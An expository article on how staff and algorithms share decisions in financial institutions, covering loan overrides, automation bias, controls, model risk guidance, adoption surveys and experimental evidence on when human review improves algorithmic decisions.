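# Human-algorithm interaction in the operations and controls of financial institutions

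## How staff and algorithms share decisions in a financial institution

Human-algorithm interaction in finance is the exchange between a member of staff and a computer system when both contribute to a decision, such as whether to lend, block a payment, pay a claim or place a trade. The system produces a recommendation, which is a proposed decision, score or action that no person has yet accepted or changed. A reviewer is any member of staff who then accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation. Banks have worked this way since they adopted credit scoring, decades before people talked about AI in banking. Lending is still the clearest example.

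### One loan application

If a hairdresser asks her bank for £10,000 to refit her salon, the bank first gathers data from her application form, her credit bureau file and her account transactions. Some lenders add alternative data, such as payment behaviour that an ordinary credit file leaves out. According to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, such data can help lenders assess people whom traditional methods serve badly (*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, consultation report, 2026).

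A statistical model uses the data to estimate the probability that the applicant will default (say, 11%). The bank expresses that estimate as a score, with higher scores for safer applicants.

The next step uses the cut-off, the score below which the bank's policy is to decline. The bank chooses it for business reasons. Suppose the bank earns £600 on a loan of this size if the borrower repays and loses £6,000 if she defaults. With a default probability of p, the expected profit is 600(1 − p) − 6,000p, which reaches zero when p is 600/6,600, or about 9%. A bank that wants to avoid loans with an expected loss sets its cut-off at the score that corresponds to 9%. The hairdresser's loan, with a default probability of 11%, has an expected loss of £126, so the recommendation is to decline.

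A routing rule determines whether a person reviews that recommendation or the algorithm decides the case alone. A simple rule leaves clear approvals and clear refusals to the algorithm and sends cases in a band around the cut-off to staff. The hairdresser's application is in that band, so a loan officer opens her file.

The officer knows that another stylist has agreed to rent a chair in the refitted salon and that the applicant's parents would help her through a bad month. The model lacks this soft information, which is knowledge about a case that is hard to record as data. The officer puts the chance of default at 7%, which turns the expected loss into an expected profit of £138, and approves the loan. An override is a final decision by a person that departs from the recommendation. Approving an applicant below the cut-off is a low-side override, and declining one above it is a high-side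 override.

This arithmetic doesn't show that the officer was right. The 7% is a judgement, and a pleasant conversation may have influenced it as much as the second stylist did. If the officer had declined a sound loan because the score was low, despite having the evidence to correct it, that would have been over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong recommendation that the reviewer could have corrected. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to give automated output too much weight. Under-reliance means rejecting recommendations that are right, and one of its causes is algorithm aversion, a distrust of algorithms as such. An officer who approves every recommendation without examining it is rubber-stamping. For a review to be meaningful, the reviewer needs the information, time, skill, authority and incentive to change the outcome.

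The officer's information may itself come from an algorithm. The FSB describes a medium-sized regional bank whose generative AI tool extracts figures from small businesses' financial documents and drafts the credit narrative for the person who approves the loan. Preparing a preliminary proposal used to take more than a day and now takes 15 minutes. The bank says the extraction is over 80% accurate, so a fair number of figures could still be wrong, and an approver who reads only the draft has no way to find them.

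Then the bank records the decision. A useful record includes the algorithm's recommendation, the final decision, the reviewer's name and the reason for any override. Without the original recommendation, nobody can later tell whether the algorithm or the reviewer caused a mistake. The last step is monitoring, which takes months or years. If the hairdresser repays, the bank learns something about the officer's judgement, but it would have learned nothing if the officer had declined her, because a loan that is never made has no repayment outcome. These missing outcomes affect all the evidence on lending.

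Monitoring can also produce recommendations. A large regional bank in the FSB's report uses machine learning to spot business borrowers whose cash flow is deteriorating. In 2022, its models flagged over 95% of the loans that went bad, at least three months before repayment problems began. The FSB does not say how many healthy borrowers the models also flagged, and the staff time the alerts take up depends on that number.

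*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of how lenders combine staff and automation, describes a good decision for a credit institution as one that is at least profitable, low in defaults and legally compliant. The study adds that other standards, such as non-discrimination, may apply. A reviewer can improve a decision on one of these measures while worsening it on another.

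### In the loop and on the loop

The officer in the hairdresser's case is part of a human-in-the-loop arrangement, in which a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts while a person monitors it and can intervene. Applicants outside the band get human-on-the-loop oversight at most. The system issues decisions on their applications immediately, while a manager watches approval rates and can halt the process.

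The term "human-in-the-loop" is used in different ways, which causes confusion. Züger and colleagues trace it to computer science, where it meant people who help to train a model and make it more accurate. Regulators then applied it to systems already in operation, and the European Commission defines it as "human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". By their account, the Commission considers so much intervention neither possible nor desirable and does not recommend it as the way to oversee AI. Züger and colleagues would extend the term to everyone who significantly influences the quality of decisions, from design onwards. The narrower operational sense is more useful for describing workflows because it specifies when a decision takes effect and who can stop it.

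Institutions include people in algorithmic decisions partly because of the law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts purely automated decisions about individuals, and Züger and colleagues argue that this has led firms to include people as a formality. A reviewer may be there to catch errors, satisfy a rule or carry liability, and a role designed for one of these purposes may serve the others poorly.

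### Other lines of business

Card payments must be allowed or blocked too quickly for staff to review each one first, so an algorithm decides and staff deal with disputed cases afterwards. Staff may review the detection rules instead of the payments. At one large international bank in the FSB report, an AI agent (an AI system that plans and carries out several steps with tools, rather than returning one output) looks for new fraud patterns and proposes detection rules. The bank's fraud analysts approve every new rule before it goes live. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. This arrangement is human-in-the-loop for rules, but staff have much looser control over payments because one approval covers a great many transactions. The bank's fraud losses fell by more than 20% in a year, though a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the agent's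 effect from that of other changes.

Checks for money laundering are slower. The algorithm flags a customer or a pattern of transfers for review, and an analyst closes the alert or escalates it towards a report to the authorities. The cases the algorithm never flags are as much a danger as the ones it does.

In trading, people choose strategies and set limits in advance, and algorithms then place orders faster than anyone could approve them. People have kept more control over what to trade. The FSB sees little evidence of generative AI in fully autonomous trading. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades by itself.

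Insurers often have to decide how much to pay on a claim as well as whether to pay it. An algorithm can settle small, simple claims and pass the rest to a claims handler with an estimate or a fraud flag, which the handler uses as a starting point. Insurers also use software to prepare work for staff before they issue a policy. At one large insurer, field staff request about 4,000 preliminary client assessments a month. Underwriters used to take one to three days to produce each assessment. Software now drafts it in about 45 seconds, and the underwriters review the draft.

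With automated investment advice, the person who accepts a recommendation may be the customer rather than an employee of the institution. The software profiles the customer, proposes a portfolio and rebalances it. It can be unclear whether a tool's output legally counts as a recommendation. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British conduct regulator, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that tools that give general information rather than individual recommendations are not regulated.

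AI agents can appear in any of these lines. Their work is harder to review because they take a series of steps instead of making a single recommendation, and the reviewer may see only the last step.

### Controls, lines of defence and model risk

A control is a step that an institution builds into a process to prevent, find or repair an error or breach. Preventive controls work before a decision takes effect. They include the loan officer's approval and the warnings on the officer's screen. A soft block is a warning that the user can dismiss, while a hard block is a stop that the user cannot pass alone. Detective controls find problems that have already occurred. For example, a monthly report on overrides checks decisions, and a seeded case checks reviewers. To seed a case, the institution places one with a known wrong recommendation in a reviewer's queue to test whether that person catches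 it. Corrective controls limit or undo the damage, for instance by reopening wrongly declined applications or switching off a faulty model.

Many banks seem to lack the means to monitor and stop their algorithms. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (IT-Online, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft. It found that 19% monitor their models for drift in real time, and 42% have no defined "kill switch" for a model that crosses preset limits. SAS and Microsoft sell to this market and benefit from such findings, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

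Institutions commonly divide responsibility for controls into three lines of defence. The first line is the business, including the lending desk and its reviewers. It takes the risk and runs the daily controls. Risk management and compliance form the second line, which sets standards and challenges the business. Internal audit, the third line, independently checks whether the other two do their work.

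Model risk management is the branch of this system that covers algorithms. Model risk is the danger of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or that people use wrongly. Institutions manage it by keeping an inventory of models, testing each one before use, having people who did not build it validate it, and monitoring it afterwards.

On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in replacing the 2011 guidance on model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) limits the word "model" to complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. This excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The hairdresser's score therefore comes from a model, but a rule that sends every application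 above £50,000 to a senior officer probably does not count as one. The agencies also excluded generative and agentic AI as too novel and fast-changing, so the guidance would not cover a tool like the one that drafts credit narratives. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They plan to request information on banks' use of AI.

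Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, addresses banks' models in Supervisory Statement 1/23 (SS1/23). Several firms praised the statement as pragmatic at roundtables the Bank held in late 2025. According to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants also worried that validation in its present form would not last as generative and agentic systems spread, because it depends on understanding how a model's inputs lead to its outputs. Some wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring the outcomes of the wider system.

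### How far adoption has gone

In their fourth and latest survey, published on 26 October 2026, the Bank of England and the FCA found that 86% of 196 respondents use AI, compared with 75% in 2024, although Legal 500 cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between surveys. Among the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, and only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The law firm also notes that ten respondents account for 62% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, so a few large institutions strongly influence any count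 of systems.

These percentages count firms. For the share of uses that involve an automated decision, the main source is still the 2024 survey of 118 firms, which Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* summarises. It found some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of use cases. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, with people overseeing critical or ambiguous decisions, and 2% of all use cases were fully autonomous. That 2% can't be compared directly with the 2% for 2026, because the older figure is a share of uses and the newer one is a share of firms. The mix of systems has also changed. Generative AI now makes up 56% of the systems that firms report, while the closest category in 2024, foundation models, made up 17% of use cases.

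In Hong Kong, 13% of financial institutions use agentic AI and another 56% plan to, according to HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90% 金融學院：監管培訓為關鍵*, which covers a study carried out between January and July 2026. Part of the gap between Hong Kong's 13% and Britain's 80% must come from differences in who answered and what they counted as an agent. Expectations far exceed current practice. IT-Online reports that 76% of the banks in the SAS and Microsoft survey expect autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031.

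### The joint decision

Staff still review many algorithmic recommendations, and this leaves a gap in how institutions test their decisions. Validation checks whether the model's design is sound and whether its predictions match what happened. But an officer can accept or change the model's recommendation before it reaches the customer, so an institution can validate the model thoroughly without ever measuring the final decision.

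A loan officer who reviews an algorithm's recommendations can correct some of its errors but can also overturn recommendations that were right. Suppose that, out of 100 applications, the algorithm alone would get 10 wrong and the officer alone would get 15 wrong. If the officer corrects six of the algorithm's errors and overturns two correct recommendations, six decisions are wrong, fewer than either would get wrong alone. If the officer instead corrects one error and overturns eight correct recommendations, 17 decisions are wrong, more than either would get wrong alone. The algorithm is identical in both cases and would pass the same validation. The FSB counts the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight among the misconceptions that weaken oversight. When designing the review process, an institution has to work out what makes corrections outnumber new errors, and whether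 it would notice if they did not.

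## When human judgement improves on the algorithm's decision

An institution that has staff review an algorithm's recommendations usually hopes for complementarity, which means that the joint decisions are better than those either the algorithm or the staff would make alone. If either would do better alone, involving the other makes the decisions worse.

### The error formula

Call the algorithm's error rate e. The reviewer corrects a share d of its errors and spoils a share f of its right recommendations by overturning them. After review, e(1 − d) of all cases are errors that the reviewer missed, and (1 − e)f are errors that the reviewer introduced. Together they give

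final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

This is lower than e only if

ed > (1 − e)f,

which means that the reviewer has to correct more cases than he or she spoils.

When an algorithm is usually right, a reviewer has more opportunities to spoil a right recommendation than to correct a wrong one. Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of the algorithm's errors and spoils 3% of its right recommendations. If the algorithm is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, she corrects four errors and introduces 2.7 on average, so the error rate falls from 10% to 8.7%. If the bank then buys a better model that is wrong in only 5 cases out of 100, the same reviewer corrects two errors and introduces 2.85. Her review now raises the error rate from 5% to 5.85%, and the bank would make better decisions without it.

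The table shows the same reviewer working with progressively better algorithms. If d stays at 40%, review reduces errors only when f is below the value in the last column.

| Algorithm's error rate | Error rate after review | Share of overrides that are right | Limit on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4% | 77% | 10% |
| 10% | 8.7% | 60% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 5.85% | 41% | 2.1% |
| 2% | 4.14% | 21% | 0.8% |
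| 1% | 3.57% | 12% | 0.4% |

Review stops helping once e falls below f/(d + f), which is about 7% for this reviewer. The third column restates this condition. When a recommendation is a plain yes or no, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. This reviewer's overrides were right 60% of the time under the old model and 41% under the new one, although her skill had not changed. A manager who relied on her old record would not notice that her overrides now create more errors than they correct.

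The table may even overstate how well she does. Developers tend to remove the errors that are easiest to spot, and those that remain are often hard for a person to spot too. If so, d falls along with e.

The formula compares the joint decision only with the algorithm's. Complementarity also requires the final error rate to be lower than the reviewer's unaided rate. In the earlier example of 100 applications, the officer alone got 15 wrong, the algorithm alone got 10 wrong, and together they got 6 wrong. The officer was less accurate than the algorithm but still helped, because she recognised most of its errors and accepted nearly all of its correct recommendations.

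### Unequal costs and the price of review

Counting errors treats them as equally expensive, which they rarely are. At the hairdresser's bank, a default costs £6,000, while turning away a borrower who would have repaid costs £600 in lost profit. A high-side override that prevents one default saves as much as the bank loses on ten that turn away good borrowers. Low-side overrides make money only if the officer approves more than ten good borrowers for every defaulter.

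To include these costs, let L be the average loss that a correction avoids, M the average loss that a spoiled recommendation causes, and k the cost of reviewing one case. Review pays if

edL > (1 − e)fM + k.

If the same reviewer checks 100 recommendations to approve, five of which would end in default, she prevents two defaults, which saves £12,000, and rejects an average of 2.85 good borrowers, which loses £1,710. If each review costs £30 in staff time, the bank gains £7,290 overall, even though the number of wrong decisions rises from 5 to 5.85. If the loans were for £500 instead of £10,000, and margins and losses shrank in proportion, the bank would lose about £2,500, because the reviews would still cost £3,000.

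A real loan officer would struggle to match her, because many defaults follow from an illness or a lost job that no reviewer could have foreseen on the day of the decision. The 40% is therefore generous for lending. It would be more plausible where the errors are visible in the file, for example when software has misread a figure in a financial statement.

### Why a better algorithm needs more selective review

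If an algorithm is wrong in 1% of cases and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors, the reviewer must leave more than 99.6% of its correct recommendations unchanged to reduce the total number of errors. Few people could do that while examining every file with an open mind. The practical solution is to give reviewers fewer files, chosen so that errors are common among them.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and 20 of those errors are in a group of 100 cases that the bank can identify in advance. If the reviewer checks all 1,000 cases, 58.5 decisions end up wrong. If she checks only the 100, she misses 12 errors and introduces 2.4, and the 30 errors outside the group remain. That leaves 44.4 wrong decisions, with a tenth as many cases to review. To get this benefit, the bank has to find a group with a high error rate and errors that a person can correct. Research on lending suggests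 that these are often not the cases a bank would think of first.

### What people and algorithms do alone

The largest experiment in this area compared human and algorithmic decisions made separately, and did not test joint decisions. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied a US car lender that ran an automated underwriting system alongside its human underwriters. The lender randomly assigned half of about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships to people and half to the machine, a design that Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) described at a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia conference. The applications led to about 140,000 loans.

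The machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit (2.7 percentage points, from a base of 26.4% of the money invested) and had a 6.8% lower default rate (1.6 points). The machine also charged 0.44 percentage points more in annual interest. Most of the loans were still running when the data ended, so part of the profit is an estimate. Among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term had passed, the profit gap was 2.5 points, so the estimates do not seem to explain the result.

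The machine was fairly simple. According to the appendix by Jansen and colleagues, it put the applicant's risk factors into a regression equation. The underwriters followed guidelines that sort loans into tiers, each with one interest rate, so a borrower who only just qualifies for a tier pays the same rate as a much safer borrower in it.

In an experiment by Jansen and colleagues, people and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the algorithm pulled ahead as loans became riskier and more complex. The study measured complexity by how far default forecasts for a given kind of loan tend to miss. Banks often let the algorithm decide the simple cases and send the difficult ones to staff, but in this experiment unaided staff fell furthest behind the algorithm on the difficult cases.

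Part of the gap came from the underwriters' incentives. The lender bid against others for each loan, and it required an exception and a higher rate for high-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters who wanted to win the bid therefore had good reason to favour risky borrowers just below that limit. Among loans just below 125%, the machine's default rate after three years was 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters', a reduction of 38%. An underwriter with the same incentive and the final say over the machine's recommendations could make many of them worse, even with better information.

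Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, looked more closely at what goes wrong in a loan officer's judgement, using more than 30,000 loans that a Chinese small-business lender made between 2011 and 2015. The lender had no algorithm to rate borrowers and charged everyone about the same interest rate, so the officers' main decision was how much to lend. It also assigned borrowers to officers at random, so no officer had an easier pool than another.

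Liu trained a machine learning model to predict repayment from the recorded data. In a simulation, he then reassigned each month's loan amounts, giving the largest to the borrowers with the lowest predicted risk. No borrower received more than they had requested. He estimated that this would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38%, though the figure depends on his estimate of how repayment changes with loan size.

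The model identified 147 variables that strongly predicted repayment. The officers' decisions reflected only 25 to 56 of them, and the officers mostly added these up without considering how they interact. For example, education might matter a great deal in one industry and hardly at all in another. When a borrower had a striking figure, such as a collapse in cash flow, the officers also cut the loan by more than the risk justified. Such figures do indicate risk, since 28.1% of the borrowers who defaulted had at least one, compared with 15.8% of those who did not.

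The same officers did well at gathering and using soft information, which the model could not do. They could look at photographs of the borrower's premises and telephone the borrower, relatives or colleagues. Liu used the part of each decision that the recorded data could not explain as a measure of this soft information, and this measure strongly predicted how the loan turned out. Striking figures helped because they prompted officers to find out more. Liu (2022), the published version of the study, describes these figures as "red flags" for where to look.

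An older study of a similar lender was much more favourable to loan officers. Wang (2014) compared a Chinese lender's officers with an algorithm that used only hard information, such as income and credit scores, on data from about 32,000 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. According to VoxEU's *why hire loan officers*, the average officer added three times his or her pay in annual profit, although some were not profitable. The results probably differ from Liu's largely because Wang used a simpler benchmark. Liu's model searched a long list of variables for interactions, and officers who add profit compared with a simple scorecard can still do worse than such a model.

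### Experiments on the joint decision

None of this settles whether an officer who sees the algorithm's recommendation would improve on it. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that, on average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people alone outperformed the AI, and to fall short of the AI when the AI alone was ahead. It also did worse at making decisions than at creating content. Lending is a decision task, and the evidence from car loans and small-business loans suggests that the algorithm is often ahead, so an officer and an algorithm together should usually not outperform the better of the two.

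In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) describe a field experiment in which evaluators working with an algorithm on loan applications made better final decisions than either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's rationale or did not. Each evaluator made an independent decision, then received the algorithm's recommendation and made a final one. According to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, a research summary by Lu, the improvement held for both correct approvals and correct refusals.

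The algorithm was already highly accurate, so the evaluators usually did best to follow it. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*) that the improvement came from a fairly small set of cases in which evaluators corrected specific errors, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. In terms of the formula, the evaluators helped because they kept f very low while correcting some of the algorithm's few errors.

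Evaluators seem to have improved on the algorithm's decisions by noticing when its reasons did not fit together. For example, it might recommend declining an applicant when most of the factors it highlights count in the applicant's favour. This self-contradiction, as Wang and colleagues call it, made evaluators more likely to disagree with the algorithm and more likely to be right when they did. Evaluators also disagreed because they judged applicants differently in general, but those disagreements added no value. A bank therefore can't expect to gain just because its staff assess applicants differently from its model.

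Showing evaluators the model's rationale increased the value of working together when they had rich information, but reduced it when their information was limited. A likely reason is that evaluators who know little about the applicant have nothing to check the rationale against and may simply find it persuasive. Lu's advice to make the model's reasoning visible "when appropriate" is sound, but a bank that adds explanations to a screen with little information about the applicant could make its reviewers' decisions worse.

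Lu also said that collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. This gives more creditworthy applicants access to credit, but the lender benefits only if the profit from their loans exceeds the losses from any extra defaults. At the hairdresser's bank, it takes the profit from ten such loans to cover the loss from one default, so even a rise in defaults too small to be statistically significant could cancel the lender's gain.

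Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, reported a very similar experiment with a large Asian microloan company, which also varied how much information evaluators had and whether they saw the machine's explanations. Neither ample information alone nor explanations alone enabled evaluators to add anything to the machine's decisions. When evaluators had both, they significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine alone. Having both led them to think again and connect newly noticed details with others they had overlooked, and some of those connections exposed the machine's mistakes. Gaps between male and female applicants also shrank.

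Lu and Zhang also co-wrote *The Power of Disagreement*, and the two designs overlap heavily, so the papers may draw on the same experiment. It is safer not to count them as independent confirmations. Wang and colleagues report gains from collaboration in general, which varied between conditions, while Lu and Zhang found fewer defaults only when evaluators had both rich information and explanations. Different measures of success could explain the difference, since a lender can reject fewer good borrowers without changing its default rate. In both papers, the most useful condition combined rich information with an explanation.

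### When the reviewer sees only the algorithm's inputs

Many reviewers see only the data that went into the model, with no telephone call or interview to add to it. There is a simple argument that such a review can't improve on the algorithm's decisions. Suppose the algorithm already makes the best possible use of the data. Two applicants with identical data should then get identical decisions. If a reviewer with no other knowledge approves one and declines the other, the difference must come from mood, fatigue or chance. Over many cases, her overrides can't lower the error rate and may raise it.

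Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, came close to testing this directly. They worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering offering its customers investments in personal loans. They trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans to predict default from seven facts, including the loan's amount and purpose and the borrower's income and occupation. The network correctly predicted the outcome of 73% of the loans held back for testing, so there was much room for improvement.

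Twenty-seven experienced bankers then assessed ten loans each, from a set of 24 chosen to balance loans that had defaulted with loans that had not. The bankers had the same seven facts about each loan as the network. They rated each loan's risk and advised for or against investing in it. They then saw the network's risk rating and gave their final advice. They received €10 for each correct recommendation among two picked at random.

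The bankers used their own judgement, and their final advice on whether to invest matched the network's in only 70% of the 270 cases. Their advice was 3 percentage points less accurate than the network's, a difference that is not statistically significant. These figures imply that in every 100 cases the bankers overrode the network 30 times, correcting roughly 13 or 14 errors and replacing 16 or 17 correct recommendations with wrong ones. Their overrides were therefore right about half the time, as the argument predicts for people with nothing to add to the data.

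With only 270 judgements, the test could easily have missed a modest gain or loss. The bankers saw the network's risk rating but not its investment recommendation, so they may not always have known when they were departing from that recommendation. They also finished the task in about ten minutes, less time than many lenders would spend on ten loans.

Involving the bankers did have another benefit, which appeared in the second part of the study, when the bank's customers chose whether to invest in ten of the loans. Customers followed the advice more closely when told that a banker had worked on it with the AI, especially for riskier loans, and they ended up better off as a result. The advice was no more accurate. The network's recommendations and the joint recommendations were each right for seven of the ten loans, and they differed on two, so the bankers had corrected one error and introduced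 another. A follow-up online experiment indicated that people felt more comfortable with advice that involved a banker but did not think it was more accurate. A bank could reasonably pay for that reassurance, as long as it does not assume that the bankers are also reducing errors. Customers would presumably also follow bad advice more closely if a banker had endorsed it.

The argument against reviewing the same inputs assumes that the algorithm has made the best possible use of them, and real models do not. A model may accept an annual income of £300,000 for a part-time cleaner because someone typed an extra zero. Its training data may also predate the closure of an applicant's employer. A reviewer can notice such problems using general knowledge that is not in the file. The model's self-contradictions in *The Power of Disagreement* can also help, since they show a reviewer where the model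 is unreliable, even though they tell her nothing new about the applicant. These are good reasons to have a reviewer look for particular faults, but not to have her judge the whole case afresh from the same seven facts, which is what the German bankers did.

### Why some reviewers add value and others do not

Reviewers improve on an algorithm most reliably when they know something it does not. *Second Opinions*, a study of the US lending platform LendingClub, used the platform's random selection of some borrowers for verification by staff. Verification gave staff a chance to learn about the borrower, which the savings bank's experiment did not. Verified borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than others with identical credit profiles. Staff's changes to the rates also helped to predict who would default, beyond what the AI had predicted. The study attributes this to better screening,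 although a higher rate can itself push a borrower into default.

Interviews seem to help in the same way. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) estimate that officers at a Chinese lender increase profit on average, and increase it more when they use soft information. The officers talk to each applicant for about half an hour before making the final decision. Similarly, in medicine, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did.

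Soft information can lose its value, though, particularly when it comes in writing. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* describes another experiment, in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications while the researchers varied how many applicants had used a large language model to write them. When 15% to 30% had used one, evaluators approved more qualified borrowers, and defaults did not rise. At 60% to 75%, the applications began to sound alike, and the evaluators put in less effort and turned away more good borrowers without catching more bad ones. A lender whose reviewers add value mainly by reading applicants' own accounts should expect that value to shrink, although telephone conversations are probably harder to standardise.

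Complexity widened the gap between underwriters and the machine in the car loan experiment, yet a large amount of information was part of what made evaluators useful in the microloan experiment. One difference is that the evaluators had the algorithm's recommendation and explanation, while the underwriters had neither. The source of the complexity also matters. The algorithm has the advantage when the difficulty lies in weighing dozens of recorded variables against each other, but a person who can ask questions does better when something is missing from the record, such as the reason for a sudden drop in sales.

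This casts some doubt on the common rule of sending cases near the cut-off to staff. A borderline score means that the expected profit is close to zero, which does not imply that the model has missed something. In a summary of their study, Lu and Zhang suggest leaving borderline cases to the model and having people re-examine cases whose features do not form a consistent pattern. In the hairdresser's case, the officer's knowledge of the second stylist was a better reason for review than a score just below the cut-off.

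Differences in pay explain only part of these results. Liu's loan officers had bonuses and promotion prospects that depended on the revenue from the loans they approved, and the car underwriters had reason to win bids, so both groups may have been pursuing something other than accuracy. But the German bankers were paid for correct recommendations and still did not improve on the AI. Better incentives may stop reviewers from deliberately making recommendations worse, but can't give them information they lack.

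A bank cannot rely on reviewers to seek out the information that would help them. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's predictions of default. In a secondary experiment, they undervalued explanations of the predictions even when the explanations complemented what they privately knew and made their decisions more accurate. If professional reviewers do the same and must click to see an explanation, they will often skip it in the cases where it would help most.

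## Over-reliance on algorithmic recommendations

A loan officer who approves a bad loan on an algorithm's recommendation has over-relied on it only if she had the information, time and authority to correct it. Suppose a model recommends lending to a café owner, who later defaults. If the model mistook the café's annual sales for monthly sales, and the café's accounts were in the file, the officer over-relied on the recommendation. If the café failed because a burst water main closed the street, she could not have predicted that from the file. Her approval was then justified deference, which means following a recommendation that she had no good reason to think she could improve on.

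Whether the reviewer could have corrected the error matters in practice. Walter (2023), a policy brief on human oversight, cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify or improve incorrect recommendations. If people cannot find the errors, telling them to be more sceptical would only lead them to overturn correct recommendations along with incorrect ones.

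Automation bias is only one cause of over-reliance. An officer without it can still rely too much on recommendations because her queue is too long. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) lists technical, psychological, social and normative factors that interact to produce the bias. This combination makes it hard to remove through training.

Complacency is a failure to check a system often enough, and it mainly affects people who monitor one. A money-laundering analyst who carefully reviews every alert but never samples the transfers that raised none may be complacent without ever accepting a bad alert. Human factors researchers call the resulting mistakes errors of omission, in which people miss problems the system did not flag. Following incorrect advice is instead an error of commission, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains in its review of this research.

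### Anchoring on the score

If a loan officer sees an algorithm's 11% default estimate before she opens a hairdresser's file, she starts from that figure. She looks for reasons to adjust it instead of working out the likelihood of default herself. She gives no further thought to facts that fit the estimate, and she tends to stop adjusting once she reaches a number that seems plausible.

The score can then count twice. Suppose the officer would put the risk at 7% if she read the file first, and that she gives her estimate and the model's equal weight. The average is 9%, which leaves an expected profit of £6, so she approves the loan. If she sees the score first and it pulls her estimate up to 9%, the average becomes 10% and she declines. She believes she has combined two independent estimates, but the score had already influenced hers.

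*Trusting the Tool* reports that people over-rely less on recommendations when they must decide before seeing them. Anchoring could explain this, but an early decision may also help by making people think harder. Agarwal and colleagues found a related mistake among radiologists, who treated the AI's predictions and their own information as statistically independent. The same radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, so a person can misjudge how much two opinions overlap and still under-rely on the algorithm.

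### Effort falls as the algorithm improves

Checking a file takes effort, and the benefit of checking shrinks as errors become less common. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this formally. In a simplified version, a right decision is worth 1 to the reviewer and a wrong one 0. A full check always reveals the right answer but takes effort she values at C. She gets 1 − C if she checks and, on average, 1 − e if she accepts the recommendation without checking, where e is the chance that it is wrong. She therefore checks only when e is greater than C.

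Suppose C is 0.1. If the algorithm is wrong in 12% of cases, the reviewer checks every file and every final decision is right. If the bank then buys an algorithm that is wrong in 8% of cases, she stops checking and 8% of final decisions are wrong. Further improvements in the algorithm then reduce that error rate. In Dell'Acqua's full model, the strength of the algorithm's signal varies from case to case, so a more precise algorithm reduces the number of cases worth checking instead of ending all checks at once. The earlier error formula assumed that the reviewer always catches 40% of errors, but this mechanism is a reason to expect that share to fall after an upgrade.

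The model also implies that a reviewer who underrates the algorithm makes better decisions, because her distrust keeps her checking its recommendations. This follows from the assumption that checks never fail. Real reviewers who distrust a good algorithm also overturn many of its correct recommendations.

Dell’Acqua tested the mechanism outside finance with 181 professional recruiters hired through an online platform. Each judged 44 applicants for a software job purely on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters worked either without AI or with one of three tools, which were right almost always, about 85% of the time, or about 75% of the time. He told them how accurate their tool was, let them practise with feedback, and paid a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The main analysis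 covers the last 32 applications and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

Recruiters with the better tool put in less effort. Those without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% tool spent nearly 10 seconds more than that, and those with the 85% tool spent slightly less. Recruiters with the 85% tool also followed it in about 74% of cases, compared with 53% for those with the 75% tool.

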